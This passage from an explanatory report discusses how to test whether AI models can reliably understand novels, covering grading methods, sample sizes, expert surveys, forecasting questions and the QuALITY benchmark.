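The best summaries impressed the writers, one of whom said a model had found something "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". Many of the errors involved subtext. In one story, "The cold settled into me" means that the narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary said the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. All three models also got lower ratings on stories with unreliable narrators, but this is fairly weak evidence because only ten stories had one.

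Four of the writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so the results depend heavily on their styles and standards. Authors are also unusually demanding judges, because they know what they meant and may mark down a summary for missing something that an attentive reader couldn't have found in the story.

Both studies tested models from the winter of 2023–24, and nobody seems to have repeated either one with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer results are mixed. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) gave models a whole literary work and a piece of criticism with a quotation removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the right quotation 62.5% of the time, which was better than human experts. But the works include *The Great Gatsby*, and Cooper and colleagues found that even a much older model, Llama 1 30B, could complete one passage from it word for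 word about one time in three. Gemini may therefore have supplied some of the quotations from memorized text.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 expert questions about language and literature. Even the strongest models had trouble with ambiguity, literary style and misleading assumptions. One question asks how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions, although he has none at that point in the play. The questions don't require reading a new novel, so the results can't show how often a current model would misread one. They suggest that a test should still include subtext and false assumptions.

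### When good readers disagree

Suppose the test asks why Ruth's father leaves the boathouse unlocked in the last chapter. One reader says he has forgiven her. Another says he is afraid she will hurt herself breaking in, and a third says he can't bring himself to admit he was wrong. An answer key with only one of these would fail two good readers. But "he forgot to lock it" is wrong, because the book shows he knows where she goes.

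A better key lists what any good answer must include and leaves the rest open. Here the answer must say that the father knows about the visits and leaves the door unlocked on purpose. Foster and colleagues graded answers to literary questions similarly. An expert wrote an ideal answer to each question, and graders scored each response 0, 1 or 2 by how well it covered the points the expert considered necessary. A response that mentioned "irony" got credit for it only if it explained the ironic meaning.

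Readers should also be able to accept more than one answer. If five readers must each choose the best explanation, three might pick forgiveness and two might pick fear. A majority vote would then make fear wrong, even if all five thought both were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing a model to grade comments for toxicity. The usual method picked a grader that performed 34% worse than the one picked by allowing for several correct ratings. This result is for toxicity rather than fiction, but questions about motives can also have several reasonable answers.

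Disagreement among readers also limits how well any model can agree with them. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), people rated stories on qualities such as how logical and complete they were. On average, one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two, while Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the median of all three. This comparison favors the model because a median of three ratings is steadier than a median of two, so the higher correlation may not mean it agrees with people better than they agree with each other. It would be fairer to leave out one reader at a time and compare both that reader and the model with the remaining readers. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) leaves out one reader at a time to compare readers with each other.

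*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models and people disagree mostly about texts that people also disagree about among themselves. A tester should therefore keep a separate score for questions that divide human readers. Otherwise, a model could lose points for holding a reasonable minority view.

### Can a model do the grading?

Model graders are cheap, and they work well when a question has a short, definite answer. On SagaScale's plot questions, agreement between GPT-4o and a human grader was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a similar finding from LiteraryQA, a cleaned-up part of NarrativeQA. Scores based on counting the words an answer shared with the reference answer matched human judgment poorly, but models given the reference answer ranked systems much as people did.

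Model graders are better at ranking systems than at grading single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which asks open questions about local knowledge, the best model grader's average scores for systems mostly correlated with people's at above 0.95, but its scores for individual answers correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.8. Foster and colleagues found that people and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 17 models almost identically, but the two graded different sets of answers, so nobody knows how often they would agree on the same answer.

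Model graders have also been too generous to false statements. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a whole novel and asked it to check one claim at a time. Its F1 was 96% on true claims but 58% on false ones. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. GPT-4 gave full marks to 64% of its own summaries, compared with 44% from the writers.

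Later studies found similar problems with automatic graders. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), an automatic grader gave five systems nearly perfect faithfulness scores of 4.96 to 4.99, while people gave them 3.98 to 4.42. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a grader that rewarded interpretations of interviews for staying on topic when people wanted more insight. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that graders of long answers were still unstable, and that reference answers and scoring guides helped but weren't always enough.

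Small grading errors matter a lot near a high threshold. A model that gets 90% of its answers right will score 95% if the grader also accepts half of its wrong answers. A model that gets 99% right will score about 94% if the grader rejects one in 20 of its right answers. When testing whether a model answers "reliably", people who have read the book should make the final grading decisions, at least on questions about motives and themes.

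### How many questions does "reliably" take?

A model that gets 35 of 36 questions right scores 97%, but the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 86% to 99.5%. The same result could come from a model that fails one question in eight or from one that fails one in a hundred.

To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 95% reliable, a tester needs 59 right answers out of 59. A model that is exactly 95% reliable would get *n* questions in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 questions and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of questions for which the chance of a perfect score by luck is below 5%.

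This short test is hard on good models. One that is really 98% reliable would pass only 30% of the time, because it would usually make at least one mistake. Longer tests can allow some errors while keeping the same standard of proof:

| Questions | Errors allowed | Chance that a 98% reliable model passes | Chance that a 99% reliable model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
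| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% | Over 99% |

All of these figures assume that the questions are independent, but answers about the same novel tend to be correlated. A model that mistakes Ruth's grandmother for her aunt may get six questions wrong as a result. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per book and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same book. With 50 questions on each of ten novels and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 85 independent ones. If the model gets 460 of the 500 right, the interval widens from about 89–94% to about 84–96%.

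Adding books helps much more than adding questions about each book. If results on questions about the same novel have a correlation of 0.1, 500 questions spread evenly over 50 novels would give about as much information as 263 independent questions. The 0.1 is an assumption, and a tester should estimate the correlation from the results.

"Reliably" could also mean that the model can read almost any novel it is given. Each novel then counts as one trial, and showing with 95% confidence that the model passes on at least 95% of novels takes 59 novels without a failure, more than most teams have the resources to test.

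### A protocol for a small team

The following design uses 20 novels with 15 questions each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 questions are worth 125 independent ones.

1. Publish the rules before testing. Name the exact version of the model, its settings, the number of books and the passing rule.

2. Draw the novels by lot from those newer than the model, leaving out sequels and books too long for its context window.

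3. For each novel, find four people who have read it. One writes 20 questions and a list of the points each answer needs. About a third of the questions should cover stated facts, a third should link distant parts of the book, and a third should concern motives and other things left unsaid. At least one should contain a false assumption, such as asking why Ruth sold the boat when she never did.

4. Put the questions to the model without the text, and to someone who hasn't read the book. Drop any that either gets right, and keep 15 of the rest.

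5. Give the model the full text without web access, and ask each question in a new conversation. The other three readers answer the same questions with the book open. Everyone gets the same word limit and has to include a supporting quotation.

6. Put all the answers into the same plain format and shuffle them. Three people who have read the book grade each answer, and nobody grades their own. They accept any reasonable answer that contains the necessary points, and they count invented events separately.

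7. For each novel, subtract the median reader's score from the model's. Average the 20 differences and calculate a 95% interval. The model passes if the interval rules out a shortfall of more than five points and the model invented events no more often than the readers did.

Comparing scores book by book accounts for the correlation between questions about the same novel, because each novel contributes only one difference in scores. If these differences typically vary by about six points from book to book, their average will be uncertain by about three points either way. Under this rule, a model also doesn't have to score 95% on questions where attentive readers get only 93%.

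If the question writer spends six hours on a book, including grading, and each of the other readers spends three, each book takes 15 hours of work. At about $18 an hour, the rate Kim and colleagues paid, the labor for the 20 books would cost around $5,500. Copies of the books and use of the model would be extra.

### How the test can fail

Paid readers may use a chatbot to answer the questions, and the human baseline would then measure AI performance instead. Watching them answer on a video call is awkward but probably worth it. Graders may also recognize the model's style. The team can ask graders to guess which answers came from the model, and should report how often they guessed correctly.

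The questions may be too easy. If the model and the readers all get 98%, the test shows that the model can follow an ordinary plot, but gives little evidence about harder reading. The choice of books also limits the conclusion, since passing a test on 20 recent thrillers is weak evidence that the model can understand *Pale Fire*.

Sending a novel's text to a company to test its model may put the text into a later model's training data, so Subbiah and colleagues used the available forms and settings to ask companies not to train on their writers' stories. Using new books for each model is safer, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

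Testing more models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten models that aren't quite good enough each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A forecasting question that resolves Yes if any model passes should therefore require that model to pass again on new books.

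## Asking people for forecasts: expert surveys and crowd questions

A test on new novels shows how well a current model reads, but not when a later one will pass. To predict that, forecasters usually ask people. Some send AI researchers a long survey every few years. Others post a question on a public site, where anyone can answer it and change their answer until it closes. Both methods have a track record on language tasks going back to 2016. The researchers mostly expected progress on those tasks to come later than it did, and the crowds had at least as much trouble with the wording of their questions as with predicting AI progress.

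### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run or helped run nearly the same survey three times, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describe the other two.

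| Survey | Who received it | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Everyone who published at the NIPS and ICML conferences in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| 2022 | A random half of those who published at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) |
| 2023 | People who published at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |

AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024 and a guide to its methods in October 2025, but there doesn't seem to be a fourth survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so most of its forecast dates aren't directly comparable.

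Most people who were invited didn't reply, which would bias the results if enthusiasts were more likely to respond. The organizers kept the invitations vague about the topic, and in 2023 they paid respondents $50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would outperform people at everything. This is reassuring about bias, but it also means that most of the dates are quick answers from people who hadn't studied the question, given in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

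The survey turns these answers into a date in four steps:

1. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a task, such as 10% by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. It shows the person's probability for every year.
3. They average everyone's curves, year by year.
4. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

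Suppose three people's curves give a 95%, 45% and 10% chance that AI will be able to do some reading task by 2030. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2030, even though the three disagree widely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgment calls. Two careful analysts can therefore get different dates from the same answers.

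### The tasks closest to reading

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, including all 32 from the 2016 survey. None is reading a story or a book, but five are fairly close because they require a system to understand questions or texts in ordinary language.

The table gives two dates for 2016. The first comes from the averaged curves that Grace and colleagues published. The second comes from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's article in *Asterisk* magazine grading the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander seems to have used the plain median of the years people named. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates only as points on a chart, so for 2023 the table instead gives the change in the expected wait among respondents who were asked to name years.

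| Task | 2016 survey, averaged curves | 2016 survey, Alexander | 2022 survey, Alexander | Expected wait in 2023, compared with 2022 | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2026.5 | 1.6 years shorter | 2022 |
| The same for open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave is on | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2.3 years shorter | 2022 |
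| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 5.0 years shorter | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 years shorter | 2023 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | 2.7 years shorter | Not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 survey as a whole "just right". By his count, the researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and he was especially impressed by their forecast of 2023 for the essay.

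The essay forecast is less impressive than it seems. Only 42 of the 352 respondents answered that question, since each person saw a random selection of tasks. The averaged curves put the date at 2026, three years too late. Compared with the published dates, all four language tasks that AI had completed by 2023 came one to four years sooner than the researchers expected. Alexander's even balance includes tasks such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, on which the researchers had been too optimistic.

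The 2022 survey did much worse. AI completed nine tasks sooner than the respondents expected, and none on time or late. It had already completed some of the nine before the survey. For example, an AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and completed five more tasks, including all three kinds of question answering in the table. The respondents had expected those three to take between four and a half and ten years.

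Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not hopeless problem, and give the same number whenever someone asks. The forecasts for answering questions with no settled answer fit this well. In 2016 the researchers thought AI was ten years away from doing this, and in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, they still thought it was ten years away. The pattern was weaker across all 32 tasks. The typical predicted date was three years later in the second survey than in the first, though the surveys were six years apart.

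These language results are fairly weak evidence that researchers' forecasts will be too late again. There are only four, and a single product accounts for three, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate mistakes. But the 2023 answers don't show that researchers fully adjusted their forecasts after the surprise. The expected wait for AI to write a good school essay fell by 1.2 years, but about 14 months had passed since the 2022 survey, so the predicted date had hardly moved.

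### Disputes over whether a task is done

The "reached" column depends on who is judging. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the same forecasts in March 2023 and decided that AI could not yet write the essay. A commenter on a forum copy of the article was surprised, because essays seemed to be one of the main things people used ChatGPT for. The commenter also counted the translation task as done after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, but Levermore and Alexander both counted it as not done.

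All of them could defend their answers, because the essay task doesn't specify the school, the grader, or how often the essay has to succeed. ChatGPT could certainly produce an essay that some teacher would have given a high grade, but that doesn't show whether it could do so on most topics and get past most plagiarism detectors.

The surveys also ask when a task will be "feasible", which the 2023 version defines as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, so an outsider has to guess what a lab could have built.

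### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). A consistent person's answers would describe the same probability curve under either framing.

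The respondents weren't consistent. The clearest figures are for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 AI expert survey results*, and from Grace and colleagues for 2023.

| Survey | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
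| 2016 | 50% chance within 40 years | 30% chance within 40 years |
| 2022 | 50% chance within 29 years | 50% chance within 46 years |
| 2023 | 50% chance within 17 years | 50% chance within 34 years |

In every survey, people asked for probabilities expected AI later than people asked for dates, and in 2016 the same was true of most of the narrower tasks. The gap was 17 years in both 2022 and 2023. The combined date moved 13 years between those two surveys, from 2060 to 2047, so the form of the question made more difference than a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

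Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combine them. For a question about reading, using each framing with half the respondents and publishing both dates would be more informative. Crowd sites could have the same problem. "When will AI be able to read a novel?" and "Will AI be able to read a novel before 2030?" may get inconsistent answers, even from the same people.

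### How to score a forecast

Alexander describes a second combined forecast on Metaculus, alongside the community prediction. This second forecast gives more weight to people who have been right more often. When a question resolves, forecasters gain or lose points depending on how well they did compared with everyone else.

The Brier score is a simpler measure that anyone can calculate. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For example, forecasters gave a 33% chance of "significant progress" in the 2018 Winograd Schema Challenge, the contest about ambiguous pronouns. The two possible scores were:

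- No progress: (0.33 − 0)² = 0.109
- Progress: (0.33 − 1)² = 0.449

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Metaculus never scored the Winograd forecast. It opened the question in December 2016, closed it in February 2018 and resolved it as ambiguous that June. The headline gives no threshold for improvement over the best 2016 score of 58%. A question asking whether any system would score at least 75% in the contest, with a rule for how to resolve it if no contest took place, would have been much easier to settle.

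Levermore gave the 2016 survey's task forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, slightly better than always saying 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.27 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So their timing was about right on average, if we accept Levermore's rulings on what AI could do, including the disputed one on the essay.

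Brier scores can't be compared across different sets of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. A fair comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions, or between a forecast and a simple rule. Alexander reports one such comparison, by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The crowd beat a formula based only on how often similar events had happened, by 1.25 points on all questions but by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. This suggests AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, although Metaculus may just ask harder questions about it.

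### The argument-reasoning question

Metaculus' *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* (2020) has a different problem, because a high benchmark score could settle such a question without showing that AI can reason about arguments. Niven and Kao had shown in 2019 that a system could solve the benchmark for this ability from word cues, without following the arguments. The Story Cloze Test had the same flaw.

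The crowd's median date has moved back and forth:

| Date of the forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 66 | May 3, 2026 | April 2025 to September 2028 |
| March 2025 | 67 | March 30, 2026 | April 2025 to May 2028 |
| October 2025 | 68 | September 16, 2026 | September 2025 to January 2029 |

The first row comes from Metaculus' page as it stood that December. The latest median has now passed, and the question has no known resolution as of December 2026. It closes to new forecasts on January 1, 2027, and Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for the start of 2030.

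Between March and October 2025, while AI was improving quickly, the median forecast date moved almost six months later. This is probably because seven months had passed without anyone settling the question, not because forecasters had grown more doubtful about AI. A forecaster who thinks AI can already do the task still has to guess when an administrator will agree. Only two people joined the forecast in those ten months, so some of the answers may also be years old.

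### Why forecasts for 2025 missed

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of its organizer, AI Digest. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. None of the questions was about reading, but five asked people to predict the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, and a reading forecast might use the same kind of question.

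The median forecasts were fairly accurate. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity contests, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

The review gives several likely reasons for the errors, based on the explanations that some forecasters wrote:

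- *Ignoring the trend.* Some people expected slow progress on Cybench because the tasks seemed hard, and didn't extend the existing line of scores.
- *Guessing wrongly about companies.* Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.
- *Overreacting to one model.* FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The review's writer then expected more than 50% by the end of the year, and now thinks this gave the jump too much weight.
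- *Starting from an old number.* The survey gave the combined yearly revenue of three AI companies as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months out of date. Forecasters expected $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of the miss, because revenue also grew much faster than they expected.

The last mistake would be especially easy to make with reading, because the most recent known scores on tests such as NoCha are for old models.

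Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so people had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty. On revenue, only 58% did. Benchmarks with a steady history of scores seem easier to forecast than what AI does in the world, so forecasts of a reading score may be more reliable than forecasts of whether AI "understands" novels.

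### Current panels and AI forecasters

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes what is probably the largest current effort of this kind, known as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. LEAP doesn't seem to include questions about reading. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth round covered AI's effect on society, the arrival of AGI and the length of tasks AI can complete, among other topics.

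LEAP comes closest to literature in a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. A reader objected that LEAP had instead asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the Institute then corrected its report. The expected share differs from the scenario's probability because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the scenario while thinking it almost impossible that most of them would.

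LEAP's experts have also underestimated progress on at least one benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the problems change over time, and later sets may be harder.

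AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction sites, which often require judgment about one-off events. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment because the human forecasts date from 2024. The Institute planned to collect new ones in fall 2026. The Metaculus crowd once predicted that AI would become better than people at making Metaculus forecasts in August 2032, but the site annulled that question, so this forecast will never be scored either.

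## One forecast from start to finish: the QuALITY questions, 2022 to 2025

In early 2022 a Metaculus user called elifland posted three questions about QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long articles and stories. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the harder half of the benchmark by the start of 2025, 2030 and 2040. The first question has resolved, and the score was almost 11 points below the crowd's last prediction. QuALITY was also part of a 2022 forecasting tournament, but its organizers concluded that forecasters had expected too little of AI. Most of the difference between the two results comes from when people made their forecasts and where the final score came from.

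### Questions that skimmers get wrong

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a person could answer only after reading the text properly. They collected 381 texts averaging 5,159 tokens. Of these, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of that is science fiction. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other nonfiction. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were too long, so Pang and colleagues cut off the endings.

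They hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four options. One question asks which option best describes Dr. Lessing's worries about his book. The right answer is that having to back up his claims might keep him from being objective. One wrong answer is that he dreads the time it will take to revise.

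Two groups then tried each question. Five people read the question and the options, got 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the whole text and answered without a time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and found the question clear, which left 6,737 questions at a cost of $9.10 each. They called a question hard if no more than two of the five people with the time limit got it right, and 3,360 questions met that definition.

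"Hard" here means that the answer is hard to find in 40 seconds, which is a bit different from being hard to understand. The unhurried readers said that a hard question required at least a third of the text 26% of the time, compared with 22% for easy ones. So most of the hard half depends on a passage or two that a skimmer is likely to miss, but a model that takes in all 5,000 tokens at once doesn't have to skim.

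For the human baseline, new readers answered 367 questions about 20 of the texts. The majority vote of three readers was right on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. If the three made their mistakes independently, each would have been right on only about 80% of the hard ones. But people tend to get the same questions wrong, so a typical single reader probably scores between 80% and 89% on the hard questions. The sample was also small. The percentages imply about 165 hard questions, so the 95% interval around the 89.1% is roughly 83% to 93%.

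The best system that Pang and colleagues tested got 55.4% overall and 46.1% on the hard half. The strongest models of the time could take in only a few hundred words, so a search program picked relevant-looking sentences from the text, about 300 words in total, for the system to read. The same kind of model still got 43.3% with only the questions and options, so the excerpts added just 12 points. Much of the rest came from guessing and clues in the options.

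### The SAT-style score

The Metaculus questions don't use accuracy. They use a score that takes away a third of a point for each wrong answer, much as the SAT, an American college entrance exam, once penalized wrong answers:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers / 3) / all questions

A blank scores zero. With four options, a system that guesses at random gets an average of one question right for every three it gets wrong, so its expected score is also zero. If a system answers every question with accuracy *A*, the formula simplifies to (4*A* − 1)/3, which is the share of questions it answers correctly without guessing, if it guesses at random on the rest.

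The top system on the leaderboard got 77.3% of the hard questions right. If it left none blank, it got 22.7% wrong, and its score should be 77.3 − 22.7/3 = 69.7, which matches the leaderboard. The second-place system got 76.2% right, which would give 68.3 if it left none blank, but the leaderboard lists 69.3. The extra point implies that it left about 3% of the hard questions blank, or roughly 30 of 1,044. It probably gained nothing by this, since a blank and a blind guess are worth the same on average.

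The builders' leaderboard, NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, comes from a language research group at New York University. These entries each set a record when they appeared:

| Date | System | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, hard half | SAT-style score, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | The builders' best system | 55.4% | 46.1% | 28.1 |
| May 2022 | CoLISA, a small model with a search step | 62.3% | 54.7% | 39.6 |
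| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR, a search method | 82.6% | 76.2% | 69.3 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | 83.1% | 77.3% | 69.7 |
| | People | 93.5% | 89.1% | 85.4 |

Differences are a third larger on the SAT-style scale than in accuracy. On the hard half of the questions, the top system trails people by 11.8 points of accuracy but 15.7 points of SAT-style score. A forecast can be compared with a result only if both use the same scale and the same half of the questions.

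### Extending the trend

Suppose someone in the summer of 2023 wants to forecast the January 2025 score from the first three entries. A straight line won't work, because the best score rose 41.2 points in the 18 months from December 2021 to June 2023, and another 19 months at that pace would take it to 113, above the maximum of 100.

A logistic curve avoids this problem. It is shaped like an S, rising fastest in the middle and flattening out as it approaches a ceiling. On such a curve, the ratio of points gained to points still missing grows by the same factor every month. With a ceiling of 100, the calculation goes like this:

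1. In December 2021 the ratio was 28.1/71.9, or 0.391.
2. In June 2023 it was 69.3/30.7, or 2.257. It had grown 5.8-fold in 18 months, which is about 10.2% a month.
3. After 19 more months of the same growth, it would be about 14.4.
4. A ratio of 14.4 to 1 corresponds to a score of about 93.

The curve uses only the first and last of the three scores, so the middle one can serve as a check. For May 2022 the curve gives 38.9, and the actual score was 39.6. This check is very weak, because curves with quite different ceilings also come close to the actual score.

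The ceiling is a guess. Some official answers may be wrong or debatable, so even a perfect reader might not get 100. A forecaster might also expect progress to stall near the human score of 85.4. Each row of this table repeats the calculation with a different ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Curve's value for May 2022 (actual score 39.6) | Forecast for January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9 | 93 |
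| 95 | 39.2 | 90 |
| 85.4 (people) | 40.4 | 83 |
| 75 | 43.5 | 75 |

The first three curves all come within a point of the May 2022 score, and only the last curve clearly misses it. Yet the forecasts from the first three differ by ten points.

Three scores are too few to estimate the ceiling reliably. The curve that passes exactly through all three has a ceiling of about 91 and predicts 88 for January 2025. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually fit three points exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. If the May 2022 score had been one point higher, the ceiling would have been about 84 and the forecast 82. A one-point difference could easily be luck, because the test has only 1,044 hard questions and a score in that range is uncertain by about four points either way.

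Someone forecasting in the summer of 2022 had even less data. The first two scores and a ceiling of 100 give a forecast of about 95. Fitting a curve also assumes that progress is one smooth process, but the early systems were small models trained for this sort of test, while the June 2023 system used GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. Nothing in the first two scores showed that this change was coming.

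### The result

Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score*, the question with the January 1, 2025, deadline, resolved at 69.7, the score of the leaderboard's top entry. The final community prediction, from 36 forecasters, was 80.6. That prediction corresponds to about 892 correct answers on the 1,044 hard questions, and the top entry got 807 right.

This was a moderate miss. Earlier, when 34 people had answered, the median was 78.9 and the middle half of the forecast ran from 70.3 to 88.2, so the crowd gave roughly a one-in-four chance to a score of 70 or lower.

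The simplest forecast in June 2023, "no change", would have given 69.3 and been off by 0.4 points, while the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 was off by almost 24. Yet it is hard to believe that AI got no better at reading 5,000-token texts between June 2023 and the end of 2024. The score may have barely changed because the leaderboard has no entry for GPT-4 or any other leading model with the full text, although several could easily have taken it in by then. One of the other entries from those months was a model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of the time. Two more, from January 2024, were the small model Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, which was already a generation behind and got 74.7% of all the questions right with the full text.

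### The scores nobody submitted

Developers were testing their models on QuALITY without sending the results to the leaderboard. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5% with one worked example in the prompt and 89.2% with none. These figures cover the whole benchmark, so the matching leaderboard figure is 83.1%, not 77.3% or 69.7. The older Claude 2.1 scored 85.5% with one example, which was also above the leaderboard's best.

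The model card has no separate score for the hard half, but we can work out a minimum if we assume Anthropic used the leaderboard's 2,128 test questions. An accuracy of 90.5% means about 202 mistakes. In the worst case, Opus made all of them on the 1,044 hard questions, leaving 842 right and an SAT-style score of about 74. With the lower accuracy of 89.2%, the worst case is just under 71. Either way, Claude 3 Opus would have beaten the score that settled the Metaculus question.

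The worst case is also unrealistic, since every reader makes some mistakes on the easy half. The error rate on hard questions was about 1.3 times the overall rate for the leaderboard's top system and about 1.7 times for people. If Opus's ratio was between these, its accuracy of 90.5% corresponds to a score of roughly 79 to 83 on the hard half. The crowd's 80.6 is near the middle of that range.

So the crowd was probably roughly right about what AI could do but wrong about what the leaderboard would show. This conclusion depends on an estimate, and there is some reason to doubt the 90.5%, because the model card doesn't say which questions Anthropic used. Pang and colleagues kept the answers to the test questions secret, but they published the answers to a separate set of 2,086 development questions, which researchers use to check a system before the final test. If Anthropic used those, Opus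 may have seen some of them in training. The leaderboard's main advantage is its secret test set, and scores reported elsewhere lack that protection.

Metaculus could hardly have used the Claude result anyway, because the question requires a score on the hard half and Anthropic didn't publish one. The leaderboard's builders had already handled a similar case in November 2022, when they listed a score of 66.9% from Anthropic and the data company Surge AI for a model with 52 billion parameters. It beat the best ranked entry at the time, 62.3%, but they left it unranked because it came from the development questions.

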